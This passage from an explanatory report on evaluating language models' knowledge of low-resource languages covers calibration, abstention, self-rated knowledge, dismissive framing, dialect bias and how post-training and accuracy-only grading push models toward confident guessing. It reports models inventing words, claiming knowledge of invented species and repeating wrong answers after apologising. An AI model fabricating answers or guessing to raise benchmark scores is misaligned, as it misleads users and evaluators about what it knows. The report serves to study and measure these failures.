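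With only 20 answers in a bin, a perfectly calibrated model at 80% confidence would show an average gap of about 7 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy by chance. A tester should therefore report the number of answers in each class and use the same bins when comparing models.

### Evidence from questions on other subjects

No published study appears to have measured calibration on facts about languages. The closest evidence comes from questions asked in low-resource languages about other subjects, such as geography and science.

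In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked four models questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Some had short factual answers, such as the capital of a county, and others were multiple-choice questions in science and the humanities. One of their hallucination detectors was a small network that took each model's internal activity as input as the model began its answer. They trained the detector on 80% of the questions in a language and tested it on the rest.

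They conclude that detectors' AUROC falls much less than task accuracy in low-resource languages. Their percentages exaggerate the difference, because chance alone gives a detector an AUROC of 0.5 but only 25% accuracy on four-option questions. The last two columns below count only the part of each score above chance. All figures are average losses relative to English.

| Questions | Accuracy | Detector AUROC | Accuracy above chance | AUROC above chance |
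|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, in Bengali | 64% | 6% | 64% | 16% |
| Capitals, in Urdu | 66% | 11% | 66% | 30% |
| Science, in Bengali | 31% | 18% | 53% | 48% |
| Humanities, in Bengali | 36% | 22% | 58% | 60% |

The detectors clearly held up better on capitals. On the multiple-choice questions in Bengali, they lost about as much as the models did.

A detector also needs training examples in the language of the answers it will judge. When Datta and colleagues trained a similar detector only on English answers about capitals, its AUROC fell to about 0.56 in Bengali and 0.52 in Urdu, barely above chance. Training on all five languages removed most of this loss. Questions about Warlpiri grammar can be asked in English, so a detector trained on answers about Finnish grammar might also work on answers about Warlpiri. A tester could check this by training a detector on answers about some of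 the languages in Grambank and testing it on answers about others.

Token probabilities, which measure confidence without extra training, were worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones in African languages than in English. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven models on exam questions translated into 16 African languages. The AUROC of token probabilities was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. If a model had to keep its error rate as low as in English, it could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. With the same answers and a confidence score that ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, it could have answered 50.8%.

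Recalibration cut the calibration error in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05 but left coverage unchanged, because it changes the confidence scores without changing their order. A chatbot could therefore pass a calibration test in these languages and still be unable to choose which questions to answer.

The gap in AUROC does not prove that models are worse at judging their answers in African languages, because they also rank their answers poorly on hard questions in English. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, which lowered English accuracy to the African level, the gap almost disappeared. When he compared questions that were equally hard in English, between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, but the models still got fewer of those questions right in the African languages. The same problem would arise in comparing a model's confidence about Warlpiri and French,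 so a tester should also compare sets of questions on which the model is about equally accurate.

Models' claims about which languages they can use are closer to the subject, though they concern ability rather than facts. In the paraphrase test by Mukherjee and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each named 187 languages in total. When asked to write a sentence in each, GPT-5.4 produced sentences that a language-identification program confirmed for 134 languages, and Claude did so for 140. Models also understated their abilities, as when Claude said that it could not write or speak Acehnese, a language of Indonesia, but then recognised an Acehnese sentence and translated it.

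In another of the paper's examples, GPT-5.4 supposedly denied that it could use Tagalog, but the test was unfair because the question called the language "Q34057", a catalogue number. The answers in these examples are also yes or no, without probabilities, so they can't be used to calculate calibration error.

### Asking a model how much it knows

A tester can ask a model to rate its knowledge of a whole topic instead of scoring its confidence in each answer. Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) did this for bacteria in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*. Bacteria resemble languages in that a few are famous, thousands appear in only a handful of papers, and the databases that describe them have gaps.

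Each model had to label its knowledge of a species as limited, intermediate (called "moderate" in the paper) or extensive. According to the study's website, *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, the first version of the question offered only these labels, the second added "NA" for models with no information, and the third also defined the labels.

The researchers first tried 200 invented species names. Some were plain English, like "Amber Field", while others joined a real genus to an invented species, like *Mycobacterium ferrum*. With the third version of the prompt, which offered an "NA" option and defined the labels, the 57 models claimed some knowledge of between 0.5% and 92% of the invented species. For a small Llama 3 model, adding the "NA" option alone lowered the rate only from 98% to 97.5%, while also defining the labels lowered it to 74%.

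The website scores each reply to an invented name from 0 for "extensive" to 3 for "NA" or a refusal. A model that always answered "NA" would get full marks, so the score means little without results for real species.

Twenty-two models rated their own knowledge of 3,884 well-described bacterial species, and all 22 agreed on only 91. Münch and colleagues compared the ratings with the number of Google results for each species name. The correlation was 0.70 for GPT-4 and 0.36 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini rated its knowledge as extensive for 1,391 species, compared with 111 for GPT-4.

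The ratings were also somewhat related to accuracy. On questions about the species' traits, average accuracy, with each possible answer weighted equally, was 72.6% where models rated their knowledge as limited, 76.2% where they rated it as moderate, and 79.7% where they rated it as extensive. The 7-point difference between the lowest and highest labels is modest, although the paper calls self-rating a reliable indicator. Using only species rated "extensive" raised accuracy on the Gram stain, a standard laboratory test, from 69.5% to 98.1%, but lowered accuracy on tolerance of extreme environments by 7 points.

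A model might produce confidence ratings just by judging how famous a language is. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* found that when models compared how well they recognised different people and things, their answers followed how famous models from different companies agreed each one was, rather than what each model could correctly state about it. A tester can check for this by using one model's ratings to predict another's accuracy. If they predict it as well as the second model's own ratings do, the ratings probably reflect fame.

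Self-reports may also fail to distinguish missing knowledge from knowledge that a model cannot produce on request. GPT-3, for example, could translate the Hawaiian word *mahina* but not produce it. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), models that could not produce a word could report either not knowing it or knowing it but being unable to retrieve it. They were about equally likely to report a retrieval failure for words they could recognise and words they could not (an odds ratio of 1.06, where 1 means no difference). A low self-rating therefore doesn't show whether asking in another way would get the right answer.

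### Adapting the ratings to languages

The bacteria prompts used "NA" as the answer both for names that were not real species and for names with no information about them. Prompts about languages would need a separate option for each case, because a shared answer would combine denying that a language exists with abstaining.

The definitions in the third prompt cause a subtler problem. They describe "limited" partly as having fewer than ten scientific articles and no complete genome sequence. That measures how much scientists have published, and a model could know this without knowing anything in the articles. A language test should ask about the two separately:

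- How fully have linguists described the grammar of this language?
- How well could you answer questions about its grammar without looking anything up?

Glottolog can serve as the measure for the first question, since its bibliography shows whether the fullest work on a language is a word list, a short sketch or a complete grammar. For the second question, the best measure is the model's own accuracy on WALS or Grambank questions about the language. Digital presence is also useful, since Arčon and colleagues found that the size of a language's Wikipedia best predicted accuracy among the properties they tried. Counts of search results would be less reliable for languages than for bacteria, whose Latin names rarely mean anything else. Male is a language of Ethiopia but also an English word, and Ik is a language of Uganda but also Dutch for "I".

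The two measures disagree for many languages, and these languages are the most revealing to test. Japhug has a full grammar but little digital text, so a model may need to rate the language as well described by linguists and its own knowledge of their work as poor. If a model's two ratings match for every language, both are probably based on how famous the language is.

The test should also include invented languages, and half of the prompts should omit the option to decline, to show how much that option matters. Collecting a confidence percentage for each answer also helps. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares models' confidence before and after they solve a problem, and a tester could similarly compare a model's general rating for a language with its later percentages. If the percentages separate right from wrong answers about the same language better than chance, they contain information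 that a single rating for the whole language cannot.

### When nobody has written it down

A model may be unable to answer because it never learned a fact that is in a published grammar, or because no published source contains the fact. A good reply distinguishes these cases, so the user knows whether to look for the grammar or whether they need a speaker or new fieldwork.

Grambank makes it possible to score the difference. Suppose the question is whether a language has articles, and the model chooses one of three replies:

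| Grambank's entry | "It has no articles" | "I don't know" | "The published grammar doesn't settle this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (it has them) | Wrong | Abstention | False claim about the sources |
| 0 (it has none) | Right | Abstention | False claim about the sources |
| ? (too little analysis) | Unsupported | Abstention | Right |

A prompt that forces a yes or no on "?" items rules out the only correct reply. "I don't know" is honest in every row but helps the user less in the last one. The third reply, that the sources give no answer, sounds just as modest, but it is a factual claim, and a model that has learned little about a language has little basis for making it. A tester should count how often a model gives this reply when the sources do contain an answer. Otherwise a model could give it whenever it lacks knowledge, and the test would not detect the error.

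A model can also say it is 95% sure that the published grammar does not settle a question, and the tester can mark that claim right or wrong like any other. A percentage for "it has no articles" can't be scored on a "?" item, because there is no known answer to compare it with.

Facts missing from a database may still appear in published research. Münch and colleagues used models to fill in missing entries for bacteria, then searched the literature for a sample of them. Among species for which the model had rated its knowledge as extensive, they could clearly check 26 entries, and published research supported 21 of them. Many empty cells in Grambank may likewise have answers in grammars that no coder has read.

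If a model is asked for a Seke word, the answer "I know of no published source for it" can be correct, but "The word is unknown" is wrong, because a speaker might know the word even if no book contains it.

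## Testing for dismissive descriptions of languages and their speakers

Even a correct answer given with suitable confidence can be dismissive, and checking it against Glottolog or WALS will not reveal this. Testers need people to judge the wording, and those people need to agree on what counts as dismissive.

### Marks that raters can point to

If a tester only asks raters whether an answer is offensive, each rater will apply their own standard. Raters can agree more easily on specific features they can underline in the text. The examples here are invented.

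| Mark | Example |
|---|---|
| Lowering the language's rank | "It's just a dialect." |
| Calling it primitive, simple or broken | "Its grammar is primitive." |
| Calling it useless | "There is no real reason to learn it." |
| Declaring it dead while people use it or are learning it | "The language is already dead." |
| Describing it only through a dominant language | "It's basically Dutch with some odd words." |
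| Answering with a larger language instead | A question about Saterfrisian gets an answer about German |

A keyword search can find descriptions that might be dismissive, but it can't determine whether they are. "Dialect" may be fair by one of the criteria for distinguishing languages from dialects, and "simple" may be fair for a three-vowel system but not for a whole language. Speakers may also take a denial as an insult, such as GPT-3's statement that real words did not exist.

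In *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society*, Milano, Plum and colleagues (2026) developed labels that could help find the sentences worth rating. They sorted 1,524 sentences from comments on a Luxembourgish news site by what each expressed about language. "Vitality" covers statements about endangerment and decay, and "recognition" covers statements about status and how people see a language. Neither label means a sentence is dismissive. One commenter's fear that "our language would die out" shows concern for the language. Another wrote that Luxembourgish is "FIRST OF ALL a spoken language", which could be a neutral observation or an argument for keeping it out of schools.

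### Accuracy and respect are separate

These invented sentences about Luxembourgish show why a test needs one score for facts and another for framing:

| | Accurate | False |
|---|---|---|
| Respectful | "Luxembourgish is a West Germanic language with about 400,000 speakers." | "Luxembourgish is a Romance language with a rich history." |
| Dismissive | "Luxembourgish has a mere 400,000 speakers, and nearly all of them know French or German anyway." | "Luxembourgish is just broken German, with no official status." |

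Both accurate sentences give the same number of speakers, but "mere" and "anyway" make one dismissive by implying that the language hardly matters. A fact-checker would accept both and rightly reject the friendly sentence that puts Luxembourgish in the wrong branch of Indo-European.

### A test with matched pairs

To test whether a language's status affects how a model describes it, a tester can ask the same questions about pairs of languages that differ in status but are otherwise as similar as possible. A dismissive answer about one language isn't enough evidence, because the model may be just as dismissive of every language. An open question such as "What is X like?" shows what the model says without being asked for a judgement, and "Is X worth learning?" asks for one directly. The tester should also write to the model in each language and record whether it replies in another one.

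The pairs need to be chosen carefully because a language's status does not always match its number of speakers or the amount of text available. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, point out that Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but little online content, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and a lot of online content. If a model described Icelandic more warmly than Javanese, the cause could be Icelandic's status as a national language or the larger amount of text. A low-status language can also have many speakers. According to *Versteasch du mi?* (2026), more than 40 million people speak Kurdish, which several states have suppressed.

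A closer pair would be Luxembourgish and Ripuarian, the group of dialects around Cologne. The two are closely related, but Luxembourgish has been an official language since 1984, while Ripuarian is not official. They still differ in other ways, so a tester needs many pairs. It would also help to ask about the same language twice, introducing it with a different true fact each time. The tester could describe Luxembourgish as an official language of Luxembourg in one prompt and note in the other that it is not an official language of the European Union. Any consistent difference between the answers would come from the introduction.

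Before anyone rates the answers, the tester should replace the names of languages, peoples and places with neutral labels. Otherwise raters' own opinions of a language may affect how they judge the wording. Since the labels also hide factual errors, someone else has to check the facts in the original answers. Speakers of the language should then read the original answers, because some insults depend on history that an outsider would miss.

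*JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors in models' replies, offers a suitable rating procedure. Two native speakers independently highlight the faulty words in each reply, explain the fault and grade its severity, then check each other's highlights. To rate dismissive framing, they would also name the mark of dismissiveness. Without highlights, disagreements can be hard to explain. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that labels for evaluative language were hard to assess without knowing which words the annotators had focused on. Agreement was too low to treat either the human or the machine labels as reliable enough to train a classifier, although none of the human annotators was a native speaker of the language they labelled.

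Testers should report how far the raters agree, with a correction for chance. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Milano and colleagues' two experts agreed on 78% of sentences, with a kappa of 0.66.

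Kappa matters most when dismissive answers are rare. Suppose two raters read 200 answers. Both mark the same six as dismissive, each marks four more that the other doesn't, and neither marks the remaining 186. They agree on 96% of the answers, but two raters who each marked ten at random would agree on 90.5% on average, so kappa is only 0.58. Of the 14 answers that at least one rater marked, both marked only six.

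When raters use a severity scale, the tester should also report how far apart their ratings were. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), two raters judged the political leaning of 95 passages on a five-level scale, without knowing which model had written them. They chose the same level for 62.1% of the passages, with a kappa of 0.44, which counts a one-level disagreement the same as a four-level one. Their ratings were within one level for 89.5% of the passages.

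The result for each pair matters more than the overall average. Suppose the test covers 100 pairs of languages:

| Dismissive answers in the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both languages | 5 |
| Only the lower-status language | 18 |
| Only the higher-status language | 6 |
| Neither | 71 |

The model is dismissive about 23% of the lower-status languages and 11% of the higher-status ones. In 24 of the 100 pairs, it is dismissive about only one language, and in 18 of those, that language is the lower-status one. If status made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. This calculation assumes 100 different pairs. Asking ten questions about each of ten pairs would give weaker evidence, because a single unusual language could account for ten of the results.

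Using a model as the rater would be cheaper, but results so far are not encouraging. GPT-5, the best model in Milano and colleagues' main comparison, reached a macro F1 of 0.50 against their labels on the Luxembourgish comments and 0.54 on English translations. A newer model may do better, but testers should first compare its ratings with those of speakers, because a model biased against a language may also fail to detect contempt for it.

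### Evidence from dialects and their speakers

The closest evidence concerns dialects and the people who use them, not descriptions of low-resource languages. Bui and colleagues tested ten models on seven varieties that they class as German dialects. Each prompt introduced two writers, one of standard German and one of a dialect. To measure what they call naming bias, they labelled the writers, for example with "Writes in Alemannic German dialect". To measure usage bias, they left out the labels and showed a Wikipedia passage in the dialect beside the same passage in standard German.

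In an association task, the model assigned ten adjectives to the two writers. Half fitted a trait such as "uneducated", and half fitted its opposite. The score is

bias = a + b − 1

where a is the share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype of standard speakers, and b is the equivalent share for the dialect writer. Suppose a model gives the standard writer all five "educated" words and one "uneducated" word, and gives the dialect writer the other four "uneducated" words. Then a is 5/6, b is 1 and the bias is 0.83. Zero means no preference, and a negative score reverses the stereotype.

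In a decision task, the model wrote short profiles of the writers and then chose, for example, which of them should apply to be a psychiatrist and which a farmworker. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.93 for education when the prompt named the dialect, so about 96 or 97 of every 100 decisions followed the stereotype.

Across both tasks, only ten of 240 combinations of model, trait and type of prompt showed no significant bias. Naming the dialect usually produced more bias than using it. In the association task, naming produced significantly more bias in about 31 of 60 comparisons, and usage did in about 13. In the decision task, the counts were about 46 and six of 60. Earlier work on African American English had found the opposite, with little bias when the prompt named the group openly.

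When the researchers scrambled half the words of the standard German text, most models showed less bias against its writer than against the dialect writer, except on friendliness, so unfamiliar spelling alone does not explain the bias. Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family.

The forced choice may exaggerate the bias, since a model with a slight preference can choose the preferred answer every time. When the researchers let models answer "None" or "Both", the bias shrank but mostly remained significant. In the association task, their adjusted formula divides the score by one plus the number of neutral answers, so a single neutral answer halves it. The adjusted scores therefore don't measure how much the bias fell.

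The naming result matters for tests of descriptions because a question about a language nearly always names it. Three of the seven "dialects", Low German, North Frisian and Saterfrisian, have their own ISO codes, and linguists class the last two as Frisian, not German. If the prompts also called these three German dialects, some of the naming bias may come from the word "dialect". Comparing "writes in North Frisian" with "writes in North Frisian German dialect" would show how much.

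In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) compared models with people. Straattaal is an urban variety of Dutch with many words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English. Its name means "street language", and critics object to the term's negative associations. Speakers may notice this kind of problem in an unmasked answer.

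The researchers gave 83 Dutch speakers an Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words and names when two categories share a key. Participants were much faster when Straattaal words shared a key with names like Mohamed and Samira than with names like Thomas and Laura. This shows that they associated Straattaal with migrants, but not that they looked down on it. The participants and seven models also rated Straattaal and Standard Dutch directly on 100-point scales. The table shows how much more negatively participants and models rated Straattaal than Standard Dutch, and how much more they linked it with low social class.

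| | People | Six of the models | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| More negative | 44 points | 6 to 29 points | −10 points |
| Lower social class | 36 points | 40 to 52 points | −10 points |

The models appear to rate Straattaal less harshly than people do, but their figures combine three versions of the prompt. In one version, the researchers told the model to answer as a Straattaal user, and every model then rated Straattaal above Standard Dutch. Without that kind of instruction, the average gap was about 25 points, roughly calculated from the paper's figures. Six models also linked Straattaal with a low social class more strongly than people did, so a model can avoid harsh words about a variety and still assign its speakers a low social status.

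In an indirect test of bias, the models matched Straattaal and Standard Dutch words with names. Labelling the varieties and the ethnic groups raised the models' bias by 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1. Because the labels named both, the rise can't be attributed to the word "Straattaal" alone. The same labels made no difference in a separate group of 40 people, probably because they had recognised the categories without them. In 100 of their 160 tests, these people gave every word to the expected name.

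The researchers found that indirect and direct measures correlated more strongly in models (0.58 without labels) than in people (0.19). The two figures aren't comparable, because the human figure is based on individuals and the model figure on averages for each model and instruction, which smooth out random variation. The researchers also doubt that "implicit", a term for automatic human thought, applies to models. For models, it mainly describes an indirect way of asking.

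An older study, *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with informal messages in ten varieties of English: Standard American, Standard British and eight others, including Nigerian, Jamaican and Singaporean English. At least 11 speakers of each variety rated the replies on nine five-point scales. They rated GPT-3.5's replies to the eight other varieties 25% more demeaning, 19% more stereotyping and 15% more condescending than its replies to the standard varieties. They also rated the replies to those eight varieties 10% more respectful, so a polite manner may not prevent demeaning content.

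At most two speakers rated each reply. The paper's near-perfect agreement of 0.97 is for researchers' counts of linguistic features, not for these ratings. Each group rated only replies to its own variety, and the messages came from different kinds of sources, including letters and Reddit posts. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the raters or the messages. Using masked answers to identical questions would help rule this out.

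The GPT-4 results show why a tester should report the score for each side of a comparison. When told to imitate the writer's style, GPT-4 gave replies that were 39% more stereotyping than GPT-3.5's for the standard varieties and 14% more for the others. The gap between the two groups narrowed only because the replies to the standard varieties worsened more.

### The standard variety as the default

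Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2026), in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, attribute such results to standard language ideology, the belief that one idealised variety is better or more correct than others. In their account, schools, employers and governments reward the variety used by people with power. That variety then dominates the text developers collect, and developers' filters remove more of the other varieties. Models trained on the remaining text treat the standard variety as normal. Users who get worse answers in their own variety switch to the standard, which strengthens its position.

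Fleisig and colleagues' data fit the claim about defaults. GPT-3.5's replies kept 78% of the distinctive features in Standard American messages, but only 16% of those in Indian English and 2% in Jamaican English. Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026), in *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, found a similar preference for the prestige dialect in Egyptian Arabic. They took sentences in Sa'idi, a stigmatised dialect, and changed them, usually in one feature, to match the speech of Cairo. Four of five models gave the Cairene version the highest probability about 80% of the time, and the fifth did so about half the time. In about 90% of the cases where the Cairene version ranked highest, the models still gave the Sa'idi original a higher probability than a version with a nonsense form, so they evidently treated Sa'idi as real Arabic.

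These preferences don't have to involve contempt, because a model trained on more Cairene text would assign Cairene forms higher probability anyway. Of the five models, only the one with extra training on Egyptian Arabic preferred it to Modern Standard Arabic, which suggests that the amount of text matters. Smith and colleagues would reply that the amount of text reflects earlier choices about whose language to collect and keep. Both explanations can be true, and a test of descriptions measures what readers see in either case.

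It is harder to decide what a model should do instead. Supporters of a common standard argue that it helps people understand each other and makes education and administration easier. Smith and colleagues reply that these benefits have never reached everyone equally, but they also warn that a model imitating a less prestigious variety may caricature it or help outsiders pose as members of the community. Speakers also disagree. In Fleisig and colleagues' study, a Jamaican speaker was impressed by how much ChatGPT understood, while an African American English speaker was disturbed by the idea of a chatbot reproducing that variety. Smith and colleagues conclude that no single behaviour is correct and that communities should have more say in the decision.

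Descriptions avoid part of this problem, since a model can describe Saterfrisian respectfully in English without imitating it. The problem returns when someone writes to the model in Saterfrisian. A model that can't write it well could say so and offer to reply in German, which would be more honest than switching without comment or inventing Saterfrisian sentences. The test should count unexplained switches separately from explicit offers to switch.

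### Facts that a respectful answer must still state

One objection to testing for dismissive framing is that many languages really are endangered and have few speakers. *Translation and data ethics* (2026) cites an estimate that 44% of the world's languages were endangered in 2025, while Smart and colleagues put the share at more than half. If raters penalized every mention of decline, models would learn to omit it, even when learners and officials need to know.

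An answer can say that a language is endangered without being dismissive. "About 30 people speak it fluently, most of them over 70" states the danger plainly, while "only a few old people still bother with it" adds a judgement. Before the test, the tester should list the facts an adequate answer must include, such as the number of speakers and any threat to the language, and count omissions as failures of accuracy. The word "dead" needs particular care because, as Smart and colleagues note, people can have strong ties to a language that nobody speaks fluently. An answer should therefore distinguish a language with no fluent speakers from one that nobody uses, learns or values.

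Models may also learn to praise every small language. No grammar of a language could show that it is "one of the world's most poetic languages", and such praise may take the place of useful information. Smart and colleagues warn against "happy talk", which celebrates cultural difference without challenging inequality. Raters should therefore mark unsupported praise as well as contempt. A model that praises the lower-status language in each pair more often is still treating the two differently. The Straattaal ratings suggest that such praise can be shallow, since telling the models to answer as users was enough to reverse their preference.

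Ratings can also depend on whether the rater uses the language. People who consistently described themselves as Straattaal users rated it about 21 points more favourably, relative to Standard Dutch, than non-users did. But 21 of the 83 participants gave different answers at the start and end of the study about whether they used it. Averaging the groups would hide this disagreement, so testers should report speakers' and linguists' ratings separately.

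If a language's few remaining speakers are elderly, it would be unreasonable to ask them to read hundreds of possible insults. Linguists could first read all the answers and mark those that seem dismissive, then ask willing speakers to judge the marked answers and a random sample of the rest. The sample is essential because it shows how often speakers find contempt that the linguists missed.

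## How post-training changes a model's readiness to admit ignorance

Post-training can make two assistants built on the same pretrained model differ in how often they answer "I don't know" about Seke, even when both encode the same facts about the language. No published study appears to have measured this effect with questions about languages. The evidence on calibration and abstention comes from trivia, mathematics and exam questions, and the evidence on dialect bias comes from varieties of English, so applying either to low-resource languages requires some inference.

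### From scattered guesses to one confident answer

Suppose a prompt ends with "The Seke word for 'water' is". A pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If the word was not in its training data, the model might put 10% on one form, 8% on another and tiny amounts on hundreds more. It will continue with "unknown to me" only about as often as its training text does, and books and web pages rarely finish such a sentence that way. The model therefore produces an invented word, though the low probabilities still indicate that the word is a guess.

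Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretrained models would make such errors even if their training text contained none. They prove a lower limit on the error rate for arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no pattern predicts. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question the training text answers exactly once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and N is the number of examples. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text, and pretraining tends to keep it small. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers, so if 20% of the birthdays in a very large training set appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 19.5% of birthdays wrong.

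Words in a small language are much like birthdays, because a model must have read them unless it can guess them from a related language, as it sometimes can. The only word list may be on a single web page. The proof doesn't cover Grambank's yes-or-no features, because each has only one wrong answer, so 2/m equals 2 and the lower bound falls below zero. Those features also follow patterns within language families. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect invented words than wrong feature values.

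Post-training usually begins with example replies, most of them by writers who know the answer. If an example gives an Ojibwe word that the model never learned, the model can't recall that word, but it can learn from the example to answer such questions with a specific word in an expert's voice. According to Kalai and colleagues, Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that tuning on new information lowered hallucination rates at first and raised them later.

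Developers then train the model on ratings of its replies. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if the ratings reward length and confidence more than accuracy, the model will shift towards detailed fabrications. This is more likely with low-resource languages, because a rater who knows no Ojibwe may well rate an invented word with a pronunciation guide above a suggestion to ask a speaker. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that raters also favour replies that agree with them. That preference could encourage the behaviour seen in the Ojibwe workshop, where the chatbot apologised and immediately offered another wrong word.

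### Calibration before and after feedback

The best-known evidence that feedback harms calibration is now dated. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its replies. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities for the options A to D closely matched how often it was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

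Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested many models on trivia and mathematics. They measured confidence by how often a model repeated an answer, sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. In more than 650 experiments, nearly all the pretrained models, whatever their size, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many of the post-trained assistants were overconfident.

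The study's most useful comparison is between three versions of one model, Mistral 7B, because assistants from different companies differ in too many ways to show which stage of training harms calibration. The first version had only pretraining, and the second was also tuned on example replies. The third had both, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of replies that raters preferred relative to those they rejected. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that DPO gave the worst calibration of the methods it compared.

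Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by what each stage rewards. Pretraining and example tuning both penalise a model for giving low probability to the text that comes next. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, moving some probability away from its top answers reduces the penalty, and training tends to make such simple improvements. DPO does not push the model to make this correction.

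The result complicates the idea that training on example replies teaches a model false expertise. The example-tuned version wrote like an assistant, but the variation among its 50 answers still reflected its uncertainty fairly well. A learner who asks only once gets one fluent answer and cannot see how much the answers vary.

The theory gives less reason to expect good calibration about small languages, because it assumes that the questions resemble a reasonably large part of the pretraining text. Almost none of that text resembles questions about Seke, so a model could be badly miscalibrated about Seke with hardly any effect on its average penalty.

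A loss of calibration isn't always a fault. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could avoid all errors by answering from a fixed list of facts and replying "I don't know" to everything else. It would be miscalibrated by their measure, because "I don't know" would be far more common in its answers than in its training text. Suppose a pretrained model assigns a 40% probability to Niger-Congo as a language's family and spreads the rest over other families. Post-training could make it answer "I don't know" every time or "Niger-Congo" every time. Either change would break the original calibration, but only the constant "Niger-Congo" answer would mislead the user.

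### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their scores on well-known tests. Kalai and colleagues argue that these scores favour guessing. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gives partial credit.

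In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues return to the argument and compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. Scoring by accuracy alone therefore favors o4-mini despite its extra errors. Tests about languages can have the same flaw, as when Chen and colleagues counted "Unknown" as a miss.

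The mathematics is beyond dispute, but it doesn't show how much fabrication comes from test scores. Developers also have reasons to train models to abstain, and some do so more than others. The 2026 paper tried four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA. It also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. These percentages follow from the scores in the paper, to within about a point:

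| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard | Abstained, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

Without any prompting, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions, while the other three models answered nearly all of them. All four faced the same public tests, so those tests can't fully determine how a company trains its assistant. Still, the safeguard supports the argument about incentives, because a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for every model in the table, even though it cut Gemini's errors by two thirds.

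### A score that makes abstention worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence above which the tester wants an answer. An answer with a probability p of being right then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 version of the paper misprints this as 2.)

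Suppose a model is asked about word order in Kalamang and is 60% sure that the verb comes last. Answering would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. At 90% confidence, answering would score 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average, so it should answer. At 75%, answering and abstaining score the same on average.

The scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both know the same facts about Kalamang and take a test of 100 questions. Each model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on each of 20 questions, and a 40% chance on each of the other 80. One model answers every question, while the other answers only the 20 it is confident about.

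| | Answers everything | Answers only when sure |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 18 |
| Wrong | 50 | 2 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 18% |
| Score when an error costs 1 point | 0 | 16 |
| Score when an error costs 3 points | −100 | 12 |

The rule helps only if the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If the cautious model wrongly estimated that it had an 80% chance of being right on each of the 80 harder questions, it would answer them too and lose 112 points on them. In Grimbly's results on African languages, confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, which suggests that this could be the harder problem for small languages.

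Stating the penalty changed models' behaviour on SimpleQA. With an error penalty of 1 point, GPT-5 scored 0.05 per question when the prompt left out the penalty and 0.18 when the prompt included it. Adding the safeguard raised the score to 0.30. Models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but they still answered too often. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models had negative scores without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

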